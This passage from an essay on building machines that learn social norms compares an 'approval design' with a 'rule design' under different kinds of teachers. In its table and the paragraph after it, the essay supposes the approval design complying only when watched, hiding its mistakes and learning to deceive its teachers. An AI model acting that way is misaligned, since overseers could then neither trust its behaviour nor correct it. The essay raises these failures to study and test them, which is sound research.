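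He wanted to include only social abilities that people inherit, and he used infancy as one guide to what those are. He argues that infants have had little experience, so we can credit their abilities to evolution. But he includes the ability to hear emotion in voices, which he says babies probably learn in the womb. Inherited traits can also be missing in infancy, as adult teeth are. His other guide is whether people share a skill across cultures. He accepts that they might have learned such a skill, but thinks it would then be general enough to include safely. This argument makes more sense for an engineer because it doesn't depend on where the skill came from.

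Better evidence from humans would show which rewards keep people interested in one another when they gain nothing else by it. The designer needs to know whether the wish for approval can develop from more general rewards, because if it can't, she will have to build it in. She can ignore whether it evolved to make people follow norms or for some other reason, such as keeping allies.

### What gets in, and when

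What the system notices affects everything it learns. Dupoux and colleagues write that babies' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. A filter like that is easy to build, but it would also respond to things that look like faces but aren't. The most useful experiments change what a young learner looks at and then check which later abilities suffer, as Triesch and colleagues did with their simulated infant. Heyes and her critics disagree over whether biases in attention are "peripheral" or belong to central processes, but the designer can study how the filter affects learning without settling that question.

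The designer also has to decide when each part of the machine can change. She can freeze a learned response or leave an initial one open to retraining. McGraw and colleagues stopped the simulated fish from learning before the test, and the fish's preference for their own group probably depended on this. Curiosity rewards a fish for whatever it can't predict, so a fish that kept learning might have come to predict its own group and swum over to the strangers.

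Critical periods in animals can help with this decision because they show which abilities must settle before others can build on them. Studies of children who leave institutions could also help if researchers could separate the effects of a child's age from those of time spent in the institution. But the best timing for a child may not suit a machine. Dupoux and colleagues note that the more freely a system learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended aims. Freezing the system early reduces that risk but also prevents it from learning from later correction.

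A machine's social environment has practical limits that a child's does not. Byrnes considers a machine that runs a thousand times as fast as a brain and could gain about 20 years of experience in a week. A thousand hours of conversation with a person would still take about six weeks, so developers would be under pressure to leave most of it out. Byrnes suggests relying more on recorded video, which the machine can watch at high speed. People could label which characters deserve admiration. He suspects children learn more by watching others than Western parents and teachers tend to think, but he doubts a machine could do without interaction entirely.

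Heyes's kind of evidence is particularly useful to the designer because it concerns which experiences children need. If deaf adults in Nicaragua had trouble reasoning about false beliefs because they had few signs for mental states, silent films would be a poor way to teach a machine about minds. The designer needs to know what conversation contributes to learning about minds, but not whether cultural selection made conversation an effective way to teach.

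Finally, the designer must decide in which situations the machine's behaviour has to hold. These may include some that no human has faced, such as working alongside thousands of copies of itself. The finding that norm-following develops in every known society provides little evidence about such conditions, so the designer can set aside the argument over whether universal traits are innate. Evidence about how people behave when they gain power or leave the community that raised them would be more relevant, but she would still have to test the machine itself.

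Testing one machine would not be enough. Five of the eight simulated fish spent more than 90 per cent of their time with the familiar colour, but the other three spent only 55 to 63 per cent, although all eight had the same learning algorithms and architecture. If five in eight is the true rate of strong preferences, a designer who raised three fish would have about a one in four chance of seeing only strong preferences.

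### Two designs for following norms

Suppose two teams each want a machine that follows norms. One team builds an "approval design", in which the machine gets a reward when someone seems pleased with it and a penalty when someone seems displeased. The machine starts with no expectation that there are rules, but it develops among many people who demonstrate, correct and talk.

In the other team's "rule design", the machine starts with a strong expectation that if someone demonstrates a way of doing something, everyone ought to do it that way. An expectation alone gives the machine no motive to act, so the team adds a small reward for doing what it believes the rule requires. Approval provides evidence about the rules but isn't rewarding in itself.

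With patient and honest teachers, both machines would probably behave well, much as the two children in the Beta example reached similar estimates after three disapprovals. With bad teachers, they should behave differently. The table gives the most likely results if nothing else in the designs interferes.

| Teachers | Approval design | Rule design |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh: they punish every slip and never praise | Complies when watched, hides its mistakes and may avoid people | Quickly learns strict rules, including some that nobody intended, and keeps them when alone |
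| Absent: people go about their lives but never react to the machine | Learns what people do but has little reason to do the same | Treats people's habits as rules and tries to follow them |
| Corrupt: they praise it for cheating visitors | Cheats visitors, but stops fairly soon if new people disapprove | Cheats visitors because it thinks it should, and goes on for longer among new people |

Raising a machine on recorded video is close to the case of absent teachers, since the people in a video never react to the viewer. The approval design would need labels like those Byrnes suggests, or some other substitute for a reaction. The rule design would need a way to tell rules from coincidences. If everyone in the videos used the left-hand door because the right-hand one was stuck, the machine might learn to treat using the right-hand door as wrong.

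Neither design protects the visitors from corrupt teachers, because neither specifies which norms are good. A machine with the approval design might also learn to deceive its teachers, since a convincing lie can please people as much as good behaviour does. A reward for other people's welfare could give either machine a reason to resist corrupt teachers, if the reward covered the visitors too. A way of judging whom to trust could do the same, and Dupoux and colleagues include this among their proposed controller's functions.

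To tell the designs apart, researchers could raise many copies of each under ordinary, harsh, absent and corrupt teachers, with the same demonstrations in every condition. They should also raise copies of two further designs, one with the features of both and one with neither, to see whether the features have different effects when combined. If the machines had signals that worked like pain or fear, the researchers would first have to consider whether harsh treatment could wrong the machines.

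Once the machines had been raised this way, a stranger would teach each one to dax with the bat and the board, then leave it alone with a block that was easier to move by tipping the board. The approval design should start tipping, while the rule design should keep using the bat. In a second game, the stranger would demonstrate one method but would not name it, react to anything, or call any other method a mistake. Only the rule design should treat the demonstration as binding. Finally, the stranger would begin to approve of tipping the board, and the researchers would count how many trials each machine took to change.

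Some of these predictions could easily fail. Long practice might make the approval design keep using the bat when alone, like the Victorian children who couldn't stop standing up when an adult came in. The strong expectation in the rule design might fade during the machine's upbringing, as the favourable starting weights did when Well and colleagues prolonged the training. To check for this, the researchers could save copies of each machine at regular intervals and give them the same tests.

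### What the human design takes for granted

The designer can ignore most arguments about evolutionary origin, because a machine with a given set of weights behaves the same whether they came from simulated evolution, earlier training or an engineer's guess. But human evolution is still a clue to which experiences the human design relies on. The brains that selection acted on nearly always developed in a womb and then among people who talked, so there was little selection pressure for them to work without those experiences.

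If an engineer copied a newly laid duck egg in every detail and then muted the embryo, the duckling would lack the usual strong preference for its mother's call. Kingsford's robots similarly have no experience equivalent to time in the womb. If babies learn there to hear emotion in voices, a robot's designer may have to build in something that humans learn.

The strength of human biases may also mislead the designer. If norms work like language in Thompson and colleagues' model, people may inherit only a weak tendency to look for rules, which may be enough only because adults correct children so often. A machine with that tendency but much less correction might never learn to follow norms. Its designer would have to strengthen the tendency or supply the missing correction, and she could find out which works better by raising copies of the machine each way.
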